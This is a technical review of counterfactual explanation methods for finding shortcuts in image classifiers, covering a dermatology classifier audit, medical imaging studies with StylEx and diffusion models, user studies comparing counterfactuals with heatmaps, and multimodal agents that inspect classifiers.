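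Limited evidence suggests that human judgments work too. On a version of Square with a weaker correlation of 0.6, Bender and colleagues compared an oracle, a human teacher and a program that knew where the relevant feature was. All three improved the classifier, while a teacher that answered at random reduced it to chance. In the DiDAE study, team members labeled whole groups of counterfactuals instead of leaving each decision to the oracle. The gain on Square was 80.1, about the same as with the oracle, but on a hair-color task it fell from 32.7 with the oracle to 20.9. The team members presumably knew which shortcuts to expect, and the team lists a blinded study with people as future work.

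One research group developed SCE, CFKD and DiDAE and chose most of the measures used to compare them. The DiDAE study acknowledges that some of its scores on the hair-color task favor DiDAE, because the team used the same labels to train the oracle and build the dictionary. The April 2026 reproducibility study is not an independent check, since Delzer and Bender had both worked on CFKD.

That study compared CFKD with four other ways of repairing classifiers when data are scarce and the shortcut almost perfectly predicts the label. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others, and CFKD was the most consistently effective. Choosing a method's settings reliably was hard when test cases without the shortcut were very rare.

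Many repair methods need labels marking which pictures contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to produce these labels with SpRAy, which sorts many heatmaps into groups. In a simple example with handwritten zeros, half of them red, SpRAy clearly separated the zeros that the network recognized by color from those it recognized by shape. Comparing many heatmaps can therefore reveal a color shortcut that a single heatmap might miss, but SpRAy worked less well with more complex features and very rare groups.

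## Counterfactual audits of medical image classifiers

Researchers who plant a shortcut know what the counterfactual images should show, but nobody knows this in advance for a finished medical classifier. Someone with medical training has to look at the generated images, describe the differences, and judge whether a doctor would count them as signs of disease. Both the images and the interpretation can be wrong, so the findings also need testing on real photographs.

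### Five skin-cancer classifiers and two dermatologists

DeGrave and colleagues followed all of these steps in their audit of five skin-lesion classifiers, although they could test only a few of their findings on real photographs. The final version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2023.

| Classifier | Origin | Intended photographs |
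|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of an academic classifier known for "dermatologist-level" performance | Clinical and dermoscopic |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic, with a later version approved for use in Europe | Clinical |
| Scanoma | Smartphone app | Clinical |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Smartphone app | Clinical |
| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller imitation of a competition winner | Dermoscopic |

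Clinical photographs come from an ordinary camera. Dermoscopic ones come from a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin.

The team extracted the apps' networks from their installation files and rebuilt them in its own software. On 1,000 test images, the rebuilt Scanoma network's outputs correlated at 0.99 with the original's, so the findings should hold for that version of the app. They apply less directly to the competition winner, because the imitation of it combined 3 networks instead of 90. All five classifiers date from 2023 or earlier, so current products may behave differently.

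The team took photographs from two collections and kept only melanomas and harmless lesions that resemble them, leaving 20,260 dermoscopic images from ISIC and 889 clinical images from Fitzpatrick17k. The team trained a separate generator for each classifier and collection, ten in all, and each took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card.

For every photograph, a generator produced a "benign" and a "malignant" version. The team kept a photograph only if its two versions fell on opposite sides of the decision threshold for all five classifiers and neither dermatologist rejected any version for visible flaws. This left 92 clinical and 100 dermoscopic photographs, or 960 pairs across the five classifiers. Using the same photographs makes the classifiers easier to compare but may favor lesions that the generators render well.

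Two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, examined the pairs independently. Software mixed pairs from different classifiers and placed the "malignant" version on the left or right at random, so the dermatologists didn't know which classifier they were auditing or which version was the "malignant" one. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like a melanoma, then listed the differences and recorded which image showed more of each one. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole set would have taken each of them about 24 hours. In contrast, DeGrave notes that several groups that developed COVID-19 detectors for chest X-rays had published only one to three heatmaps as part of their evaluations.

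For the first 100 pairs, the dermatologists described the differences in their own words. The team then grouped these descriptions into a list for the remaining pairs, and the dermatologists could still add to it. This is a sensible way to look for unsuspected shortcuts, because a standard checklist of melanoma signs doesn't cover features of the photograph itself, such as a pink tint.

### What changed between the two versions

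For each attribute, the team calculated how often it was stronger in the "malignant" version and how often in the "benign" one, then averaged the two dermatologists' results. Suppose one dermatologist sees a pinker "malignant" version in 30 of 100 pairs and a pinker "benign" version in 8, while the other's counts are 20 and 12. The averages are 25 and 10 percent. Because 25 is more than twice 10, the team would count pinkness as associated with malignancy for that classifier.

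For every classifier, the most common difference between paired images was how dark the lesion was, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs. The "malignant" version usually had the darker lesion, as a dermatologist would expect, except with ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, a type of image absent from its training data. The lesion in the "malignant" version also usually had more colors. For three classifiers, the "malignant" versions showed irregular pigment networks (mesh-like patterns in the lesion), and those for SIIM-ISIC in particular showed a blue-white haze. Both are established signs of melanoma.

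The attributes outside the lesion are harder to justify.

| Attribute | Effect on the prediction | What it might stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Pink tint | Toward benign for DeepDerm, toward malignant for Scanoma | Lighting or the camera's color balance |
| Hair | Usually toward benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes toward malignant in clinical ones | Where on the body the lesion is |
| Skin grooves | Toward benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | Place on the body, age or sun exposure |
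| Brown spots | Differs between classifiers | Age or sun damage |
| Darker background skin | Toward malignant in clinical images | Skin tone, shadow or lighting |

Pink tint had opposite effects on different classifiers, which is a reason to suspect that it is a shortcut. If a pink photograph were real evidence of melanoma, it should shift every melanoma classifier's prediction in the same direction. This argument is weaker for DeepDerm, which learned to recognize malignant lesions in general, but the other four classifiers all predict melanoma, and they also disagreed about several background attributes.

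"Darker background skin" covers several changes. In some image pairs, only the skin next to the lesion became darker, which in effect made the lesion larger. In other pairs, an area in shadow or the whole background became darker. An image-wide shortcut is a plausible explanation only where the whole background changed.

### Shifting the color of real photographs

The evidence for pink tint is stronger than for the other background attributes because the team tested it without a generator. They converted every ISIC photograph to a color format that stores lightness separately, shifted the color of every pixel by the same amount, and converted the photograph back. They tried shifts toward many hues and chose an amount that was visible but still looked plausible. They compared each classifier's output before and after the shift.

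The results matched the trend in the counterfactual images. Pinker photographs made DeepDerm's predictions more benign and Scanoma's more malignant. The largest average change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a decision threshold of 0.50, a drop of that size would change the prediction for a photograph scored 0.60 from malignant to benign. The average doesn't show how many photographs were close enough to the threshold for this to happen.

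This check rules out the most worrying explanation, that the tint was an artifact of the generator, because it used real photographs and left the lesion's outline, the hair and the skin texture unchanged. DeGrave's thesis repeats the test with two other ways of shifting color and reaches similar conclusions, with largest average changes of 0.13 and 0.18. Digital cameras make the same kind of adjustment when they correct for the color of the light, so a different camera or setting could plausibly have the same effect. But the test covered only dermoscopic images, and most of the ISIC photographs show light skin.

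The color shift also shows that the frequency of an attribute in counterfactuals is a poor measure of how strongly a classifier responds to it. The dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42 percent of pairs, yet DeepDerm reacted most strongly to the shift. A generator may change tint often because tint is easy to change, or because it slightly affects the classifier's output in many photographs. If a classifier is very sensitive to tint, a change too faint for the dermatologists to notice may reverse its prediction.

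Brightness was harder to test, because the conclusions varied considerably among the three methods the thesis describes for making clinical photographs lighter or darker. One reason may be that changing brightness can also change contrast. Halving pixel values of 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0.1 and 0.4, which also halves the difference between them, while subtracting 0.1 from each gives 0.1 and 0.7 and leaves the difference unchanged. A classifier that uses the contrast between a lesion and the surrounding skin would respond differently to the two kinds of darkening. There is therefore good evidence for an effect of lighting color but not of lighting brightness, and the brightness tests did not settle whether darker background skin represents skin tone or lighting.

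The team ran no comparable check for hair, skin grooves, brown spots or pigment networks, because it had no reliable way to change one of these without changing anything else. The evidence for them is the counterfactual images and the red-dot test, in which the improved generator left an irrelevant mark unchanged. The classifiers probably respond to these attributes, but this is less certain than for tint.

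Sometimes investigators can run the test on the patient. DeGrave describes earlier work on a skin-cancer classifier approved for use in Europe. Investigators compared its outputs before and after marking the skin with gentian violet, a surgical ink. The outputs changed, so the classifier relied partly on the ink. Photographing the same lesions before and after shaving the surrounding skin would similarly test whether it relies on hair.

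The audit is weaker evidence about heatmaps than about the classifiers. DeGrave and colleagues "surmise" that heatmaps would be unlikely to identify most of these attributes, but they did not repeat the blinded annotation with heatmaps. Their view is plausible for tint, but a heatmap could at least have highlighted the lesion when the attribute was its darkness.

### Known signs, confounders and new hypotheses

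*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, by Oran Lang and others, mostly at Google, applied a similar approach to a wider range of medical images. It appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in the journal *eBioMedicine* in 2024. It covers eight tasks using chest X-rays and photographs of the outer eye or retina. Doctors aren't trained to make some of these predictions, such as recognizing a smoker from a photograph of the retina.

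The team used StylEx, which changes one attribute at a time, to find attributes that changed the classifier's output by more than 0.15 in many images. They applied it only to classifiers with an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more, because there is little point in explaining a classifier that has learned little. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists then discussed what each attribute was and why it might help the classifier, and sorted the attributes into known signs, likely confounders (which occur with the disease in the data but aren't signs of it) and possible discoveries.

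| Prediction | Attribute that made it more likely | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spoke-shaped clouding of the lens | Known sign |
| Smoker | Wider veins in the retina | Known association |
| High blood pressure | Narrower arteries in the retina | Known association |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Enlarged left side of the heart | Known sign |
| Low hemoglobin | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Likely confounder |
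| Abnormal chest X-ray | A change in exposure | Likely confounder |
| High blood sugar | Paler edge of the eyelid | New hypothesis |

The known signs are a useful check on the method because StylEx found them without anyone specifying them in advance. The eyeliner is a clear shortcut. Low hemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eye makeup. The team had trained the same network to predict sex, and the eyeliner attribute also made it more likely to predict "female". Checking whether an attribute also changes predictions of age or sex is a simple way to find such links, although a real sign of disease can also be more common in one sex.

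Another suspicious attribute was corneal arcus, a pale ring at the edge of the cornea that becomes more common with age. A thicker ring made the classifier less likely to predict high blood sugar, although blood sugar tends to rise with age. The photographs came from a screening program for diabetic eye disease that sends its sickest patients elsewhere for treatment. The panel suggested that the older people who remained in the program were therefore healthier than average. If so, the classifier used a real anatomical feature as a shortcut and could fail in a clinic that keeps its sickest patients.

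The exposure of the chest X-rays is the clearest image-wide property in the study, but the paper describes it inconsistently. The results section links overexposed, darker X-rays with a prediction of "abnormal", while the abstract and discussion link that prediction with underexposed ones. The panel suspected that portable machines, which hospitals often use for sicker patients, explained the link. Lightening and darkening real X-rays with software, as DeGrave and colleagues did with skin photographs, would show which direction is right, and could also show whether exposure alone affects the classifier.

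The exposure attribute belonged to the classifier of abnormal X-rays, not the one that predicted race. Collarbone position had an unexpected effect on predicted race, possibly because the ratio of White to Black patients in the training data was higher among bedside X-rays than among standing ones. The panel had expected the opposite based on general hospitalization rates, so counting the training images was more informative.

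The new hypotheses have the least support. Eyelid oil gland disease is more common in people with diabetes, and the panel thought this could explain the paler eyelids. But the study did not test that explanation, and the team says its method is not designed to establish causes. An unfamiliar attribute could equally be a confounder that nobody on the panel recognized.

### Retinal images that look real

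Counterfactual images can look realistic to specialists and still explain the classifier poorly. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, used the diffusion method DVCE to add or remove signs of diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes). They intended the images partly for teaching doctors and patients, so realism mattered.

In the realism test, six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers saw two real photographs and one generated image for up to 20 seconds and had to pick out the generated one. They were right 36.3 percent of the time, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. When the image came from an older method that does not use a diffusion model, the ophthalmologists found it about 90 percent of the time. The diffusion model's images were easier to spot when it had removed disease than when it had added it,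 possibly because it smoothed the picture while erasing lesions. The experts did better than chance on cross-sectional scans of the retina.

In another test, five ophthalmologists judged whether 20 real and 20 generated images showed retinopathy serious enough for a referral. They were right for 81 percent of the real images and 78 percent of the generated ones. However, the team used only generated images that more than five participants in the first test had mistaken for real, so this result describes the most convincing images rather than typical ones. The sample was also too small to rule out a considerable difference in accuracy between real and generated images.

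Neither test checked whether the classifier relies on the lesions that the method adds. If a slight blur had changed the classifier's answer, an ophthalmologist could still have found the added lesions realistic, graded the image correctly and overlooked the blur.

When Ilanchezian and colleagues used only the ordinary classifier to guide the method, the lesions it added to healthy eyes were hardly noticeable. Clear lesions appeared when they brought in an adversarially robust classifier, whose balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on healthy and on diseased eyes) was 74 percent, compared with 81 percent for the ordinary one. As in the ImageNet tests of DVCE, the visible changes may therefore come from the robust classifier rather than from the one a clinic would want to use. Lesions also became more numerous and sharper as the team relaxed the penalty for changing the original image,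 so the amount of visible disease depends partly on that setting.

A direct test would be to copy only the added lesions into the original photograph and run the ordinary classifier on the result. If the diagnosis changed, the lesions would be enough to explain the change. If it did not, some less visible difference between the two images must have contributed.

### Disagreement among experts

The skin-lesion audit gives only a rough idea of how often experts disagree about what a counterfactual shows. The two dermatologists usually agreed on whether an attribute mattered to a classifier and in which direction, but not on how often it changed. An average of 25 percent can mean that both noted the attribute in a quarter of the pairs, or that one noted it in half and the other never did. The team published the two sets of answers side by side and advised against fine comparisons of the percentages.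 Both dermatologists were also coauthors. Blinding protected their comparisons of individual images from bias, but not the later discussion of what the differences meant.

The accounts of the audit changed most in that discussion. In one example, ModelDerm had missed a melanoma, and the image's "malignant" counterfactual was redder than its "benign" one. The 2023 preprint compares the redness to a pattern typical of another, premalignant skin condition. DeGrave's thesis drops this comparison and says that the redness does not match the pink rim sometimes seen around melanomas. The preprint also presents darker background skin as evidence of how bias against dark skin may arise, while the thesis says that the precise explanation is unclear. Both versions report the same observations, a redder lesion and darker skin.

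The Google study cannot show how often specialists disagree, because its panel had one ophthalmologist for the eye images and one radiologist for the X-rays, and it worked toward a consensus. The team acknowledges that in some cases the experts could see a change but could not describe or explain it. These cases matter when searching for shortcuts, because an image-wide property like grain or compression may have no medical name. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that the way people usually describe images can hide attributes that only a network uses.

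Experts' agreement with a classifier is not a reliable guide to its accuracy. When dermatologists judged which of two images looked more malignant, they usually picked the same one as the classifier. They agreed most often with Scanoma, although other classifiers were more accurate. With ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, they agreed less often than chance.

### Telling a real sign from a shortcut

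Medical guidelines are a reasonable first check on whether a classifier relies on shortcuts, but they can omit a useful feature or include one that the classifier misuses. No established guideline for diagnosing melanoma lists brown spots on the surrounding skin. Yet DeGrave cites a later study in which melanomas had sun-damaged skin around them more often than harmless moles did, so a classifier that uses the spots may have found a real signal. Redness appears in descriptions of both melanoma and some harmless lesions, and a classifier can use it in the wrong way.

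It is more useful to ask whether the link between the attribute and the disease would hold in a different clinic or population, or with a different camera. A cataract is a clouding of the lens, so that link should hold everywhere. The link between eyeliner and low hemoglobin depends on who wears makeup, and the link between pink tint and melanoma depends on how people took the photographs. For less obvious attributes, auditors need records of where each image came from, which equipment produced it and why the patient was there. If pink tint predicts melanoma across a collection but not within any single clinic, the clinic is the likely explanation.

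Changing an attribute by program shows only that the classifier responds to it, not whether that response is medically justified. DeGrave and colleagues consider the dependence on tint almost certainly undesirable, and they found no dermatological literature that treats a pink tint as a sign of melanoma.

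## Whether people find more with counterfactuals

The dermatologists in the skin-lesion audit saw only counterfactual images, so the audit doesn't show whether heatmaps or ordinary photographs would work as well. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) gave separate groups of people different explanations of the same classifier, which had learned to use an object's color, and compared their conclusions with the known answer.

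### Two animals with planted biases

The team generated pictures of two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy, so that nobody would already know them. Each animal has four blocks for its spine and four for its legs. One pair of legs is always extended, and the other pair is further inward on a Peeky and further outward on a Stretchy. On a scale from 0 (inward) to 1 (outward), Peekies go up to 0.52 and Stretchies start at 0.48. Between those values, the legs aren't enough to tell the animals apart, so a classifier can do better by also using other clues.

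Color was one such clue, since Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue when the legs were ambiguous. Block shape also differed when the legs were clear, with mostly cubes on Peekies and mostly rounded blocks on Stretchies. But shape was random when the legs were ambiguous, so it added no information. Color and shape occupy the same pixels, so highlighting the animal would not show which of them mattered. Background color and posture were unrelated to the type of animal.

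The team measured what the trained classifier used by redrawing pictures with only one attribute changed and comparing the outputs. In the table, R² is the share of variation in the output's change that a linear fit to the attribute's change explains.

| Attribute changed | Answers that flipped (%) | Median change in logit | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7 | 2.49 | 0.93 |
| Animal color | 7.1 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
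| Block shape | 3.9 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Bending | 3.6 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Background color | 2.6 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

Changing the background flipped almost as many answers as changing the block shape, but its effect had no consistent direction. The team therefore counted legs, color and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant.

### Counterfactuals from an invertible network

The classifier was an invertible neural network, which converts a picture $x$ into a list of features $z = \varphi(x)$ and can convert the features back into exactly the same picture. Its output is a weighted sum of the features, $w^T z + b$. To make a counterfactual, the team took a step along the weight vector $w$ and converted the result back:

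$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(\varphi(x) + \alpha w)$$

The step changes the output by $\alpha w^T w$. If $w$ is (3, 4), $w^T w$ is 25, so a step with $\alpha$ = 0.4 raises the output by 10, perhaps from -5 to 5. The method needs no search. It also needs no separate generator, which might leave out something the classifier uses. However, the classifier itself has to be invertible, so an auditor can't apply the method to an ordinary finished classifier.

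Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *ECINN*, instead average the features of all training pictures that the network assigns to each class, then shift a picture's features by the difference between two of these averages. They expect properties unrelated to the class, such as the background, to cancel out in the averages. But a background that differs between the classes would not cancel out, so it could change in the counterfactual even if it had little effect on the classifier.

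### Counterfactuals against a sorted grid

Sixt and colleagues compared their counterfactuals with a simple alternative, a grid of 50 pictures sorted into five columns by the classifier's output, from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. In a first study, 43 people used only this grid. 49 percent of them recognized that color was relevant, compared with 86 percent for leg position, so other methods had room to do better.

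The team preregistered the main study, fixing its hypotheses and statistical tests before collecting data. It recruited 240 people with academic degrees through an online platform and assigned 80 to each of three conditions. One group used the sorted grid. The second saw a grid with the same layout, but each row showed versions of one picture, altered to produce each column's output. The third saw "concepts", sets of pictures with highlighted regions where a pattern in the network's internal responses was strong.

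Participants watched three tutorial videos and had to pass comprehension tests. They then rated each of the five attributes as relevant or irrelevant and explained their answers. The team excluded 48 people, mostly because their explanations showed serious misunderstandings or contained copied text, and analyzed the other 192. The table shows the percentage of correct answers; random guessing would give 50%.

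| Condition | People | Overall | Legs | Color | Background | Shape | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 62 | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 79.0 | 90.3 | 71.0 |
| Sorted grid | 71 | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 95.8 | 93.0 | 70.4 |
| Concepts | 59 | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 | 32.2 |

The team had predicted that counterfactuals would beat the grid overall, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.441). Counterfactuals did better for color and legs and worse for the background. All three differences were significant after correction for multiple tests, but they are weaker evidence because the team had not preregistered the comparisons of single attributes. Results for the grid varied between the two studies. In the first, 86.0 percent of people using the grid were right about the background, much closer to the 79.0 percent with counterfactuals.

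The written answers suggest why color was hard to find in the grid. Some people expected every picture to fit the rule, so a few blue Stretchies convinced them that color was irrelevant. Most people who reasoned this way missed the color bias. In a row of counterfactuals, the same animal changes color as the output changes, so less unrelated variation distracts the viewer.

People who saw concepts scored below chance. Several complained that the highlighting covered the whole animal, which could mean that color, shape or rotation mattered. A heatmap of a red car is ambiguous in the same way, but the study did not test heatmaps. The concepts also correlated only weakly with the classifier's output (0.21 to 0.34), so the low score may partly reflect a poor choice of concepts.

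### False alarms from a faint change

Background color did not affect the classifier in any consistent way, but it changed slightly in the counterfactuals. Of the people who saw them, 21 mentioned this change. Twelve of those concluded that the background was relevant, and the other 9 considered the change too small to matter. Those 12 would account for nearly all of the group's 13 wrong answers about the background.

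The team trained a second network to estimate each attribute from a picture and used it to measure how much the attributes varied across a row of counterfactuals. On a scale from 0 to 1, the background varied by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.440 for animal color and 0.662 for leg position.

Even an exact inverse can produce such a change. Suppose a picture has only an animal color $c$ and a background color $g$, and the network's two features are $c$ and $g + 0.1c$. The classifier uses only the first feature, so the background has no effect on its output. If $c$ is 0.2 and $g$ is 0.5, the features are 0.2 and 0.52. A step along the weight vector raises the first to 0.7 and leaves the second at 0.52. Converting back to colors gives a background of $0.52 - 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.45$. The background changes only because the second feature mixes it with the animal's color. The study did not trace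 the cause of the faint changes it found, so this is only one possible explanation.

Telling people to ignore faint changes would have helped here, but it could make them miss a real shortcut, such as a slight tint. Changing only the background, as the team did to establish the correct answers, is a safer check.

The task was also easier than a real audit because the questionnaire named the five attributes, so participants didn't have to think of color themselves before deciding whether it mattered. In pilot studies, people judged a model to be fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased, much like the heatmap users who noticed a problem but gave the shortcut model a middling rating.

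### Predicting the answer of a pneumonia classifier

*GANterfactual* compared counterfactuals directly with heatmaps, using a different task. Its 118 participants, only eight of whom had healthcare experience, predicted how a classifier would label 12 chest X-rays. The classifier was for detecting pneumonia, which mainly shows up as cloudy areas in the lungs. It mislabeled half of the chosen X-rays, so diagnosing them correctly did not help participants predict its answers.

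Each person could move a slider to blend the X-ray with a counterfactual, a LIME heatmap or an LRP heatmap. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) passes the output score backward through the network and divides it among the neurons of each layer until it reaches the pixels.

People with counterfactuals predicted the classifier's answers much more accurately than people with LRP or LIME. The effect size (the difference between group averages divided by the standard deviation) was 1.47 for LRP and 1.55 for LIME. If the scores followed a normal distribution, an effect of 1.47 would place the average counterfactual user above about 93 percent of LRP users.

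However, a counterfactual can reveal the classifier's answer. In a separate test, the method changed that answer for about 95 percent of X-rays. So if the lungs become cloudier as the slider moves, the classifier almost certainly labeled the original healthy. Participants could use this rule without learning anything else about the classifier, and they could confirm it because they saw the correct answer after every prediction. The heatmaps did not show a direction of change, and the team had removed negative scores because those scores confused people in a pilot study.

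Participants' descriptions of the classifier are better evidence that they understood it. After the prediction task, they wrote what they thought the classifier paid attention to, and two annotators checked whether they had mentioned cloudiness, clarity or a related property. Counterfactual users also did better on this measure, with effect sizes of 0.85 over LRP and 0.66 over LIME. Heatmap users often named regions instead, such as the abdomen or the spine. This supports the idea that heatmaps leave people to guess which property of a region matters.

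Cloudiness is a legitimate sign of pneumonia, though, so participants didn't have to discover a shortcut. The counterfactuals also exaggerated the cloudiness, because the team had trained the generator to make the classifier certain of the opposite answer. Counterfactuals for a classifier that relied on faint grain might not be so obvious. The study also lacked a group that saw only X-rays and the classifier's answers, which had been a strong alternative to counterfactuals in the study of invented animals.

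*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) also used a task other than finding shortcuts. Two radiologists rated their confidence that each of 240 predictions was correct, once with traditional attribution methods and once with an animated counterfactual. The counterfactual display included a heatmap of the changes, so the study did not test counterfactuals on their own.

### More recent user studies

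A brief search found no user study from 2025 or 2026 that compares heatmaps with counterfactuals on a color or texture shortcut. In one of the closest studies, *Do explanations expose bias?* (Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues, 2025), 40 people saw LRP heatmaps from a fair face-recognition model and from two biased models, whose training data showed either light-skinned or dark-skinned faces only from the front. People preferred the fair model to one biased model in 52.8 percent of trials, close to chance, but preferred the other biased model to the fair one in 58.1 percent. The bias concerned pose, and the study did not include counterfactuals.

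*DEXTER* (2025) asked 100 online workers to judge whether generated images matched Grad-CAM heatmaps in perceptual features, such as shape, texture and color, or in meaning. The study measured whether the two explanations resembled each other but didn't test whether either helps someone find a shortcut.

### Multimodal models as inspectors

Software can also inspect the pictures. A multimodal model, which processes both pictures and text, can describe a difference in words, unlike the oracles that replaced users in the retraining experiments. *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) used such models to describe the changes in many counterfactual pairs. A language model then summarized the descriptions as possible rules, and other software tested the rules by editing pictures and checking whether the classifier's answer changed.

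The team tested this on 12 classifiers that detected objects by color or material, such as "cyan object" or "yellow rubber object", in computer-generated scenes. The hidden rule ranked first for 11 of them. When the software described each picture separately instead of what had changed, it found only 4 of the rules. These rules were the classifiers' intended tasks, not shortcuts, but the result shows a model can identify a color or material from counterfactual pairs.

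Zablocki and colleagues also tested a driving classifier with a planted shortcut. It had learned to answer "cannot turn right" when there were vehicles in the left lane. They report that 35 percent of people who inspected counterfactuals in an earlier study missed the shortcut. Their system listed dense traffic in the left lane among its three strongest explanations. It also suggested a dark road and a bright dashboard, but discarded both because they were almost unrelated to the classifier's answers. The people who saw the background change in the animal pictures had no such check. Still, one success with one localized shortcut does not establish that the system is more reliable than people.

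Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, let a multimodal model design its own tests. Their agent proposes a property, generates or edits pictures to test it, and runs the classifier on them. It then predicts which new pictures will score high or low and revises its explanation if the predictions are wrong. The team tested the agent on 130 simulated classifiers, each of which combined an object detector with a rule, such as lowering the score for a bus unless the bus was red.

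In comparisons with three other automated methods, a language model judged the agent's explanations closer to the truth about 60 percent of the time when the planted dependence was strong. When either of two attributes was enough for a high score, the agent found both in only one of five cases, probably because it stopped after finding the first. An auditor could miss a second shortcut in the same way. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, so newer models may do better.

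The main results combine 18 types of dependence, so they don't show how well the agent recognized color. The planted attributes describe objects, their surroundings or people, not the sharpness or tint of the whole picture. The agent's instructions list lighting and image quality as possible causes, but the experiments don't test whether it would find them. Testing this would require classifiers with planted image-wide shortcuts, and image-editing software that doesn't itself alter the grain or compression traces being studied.
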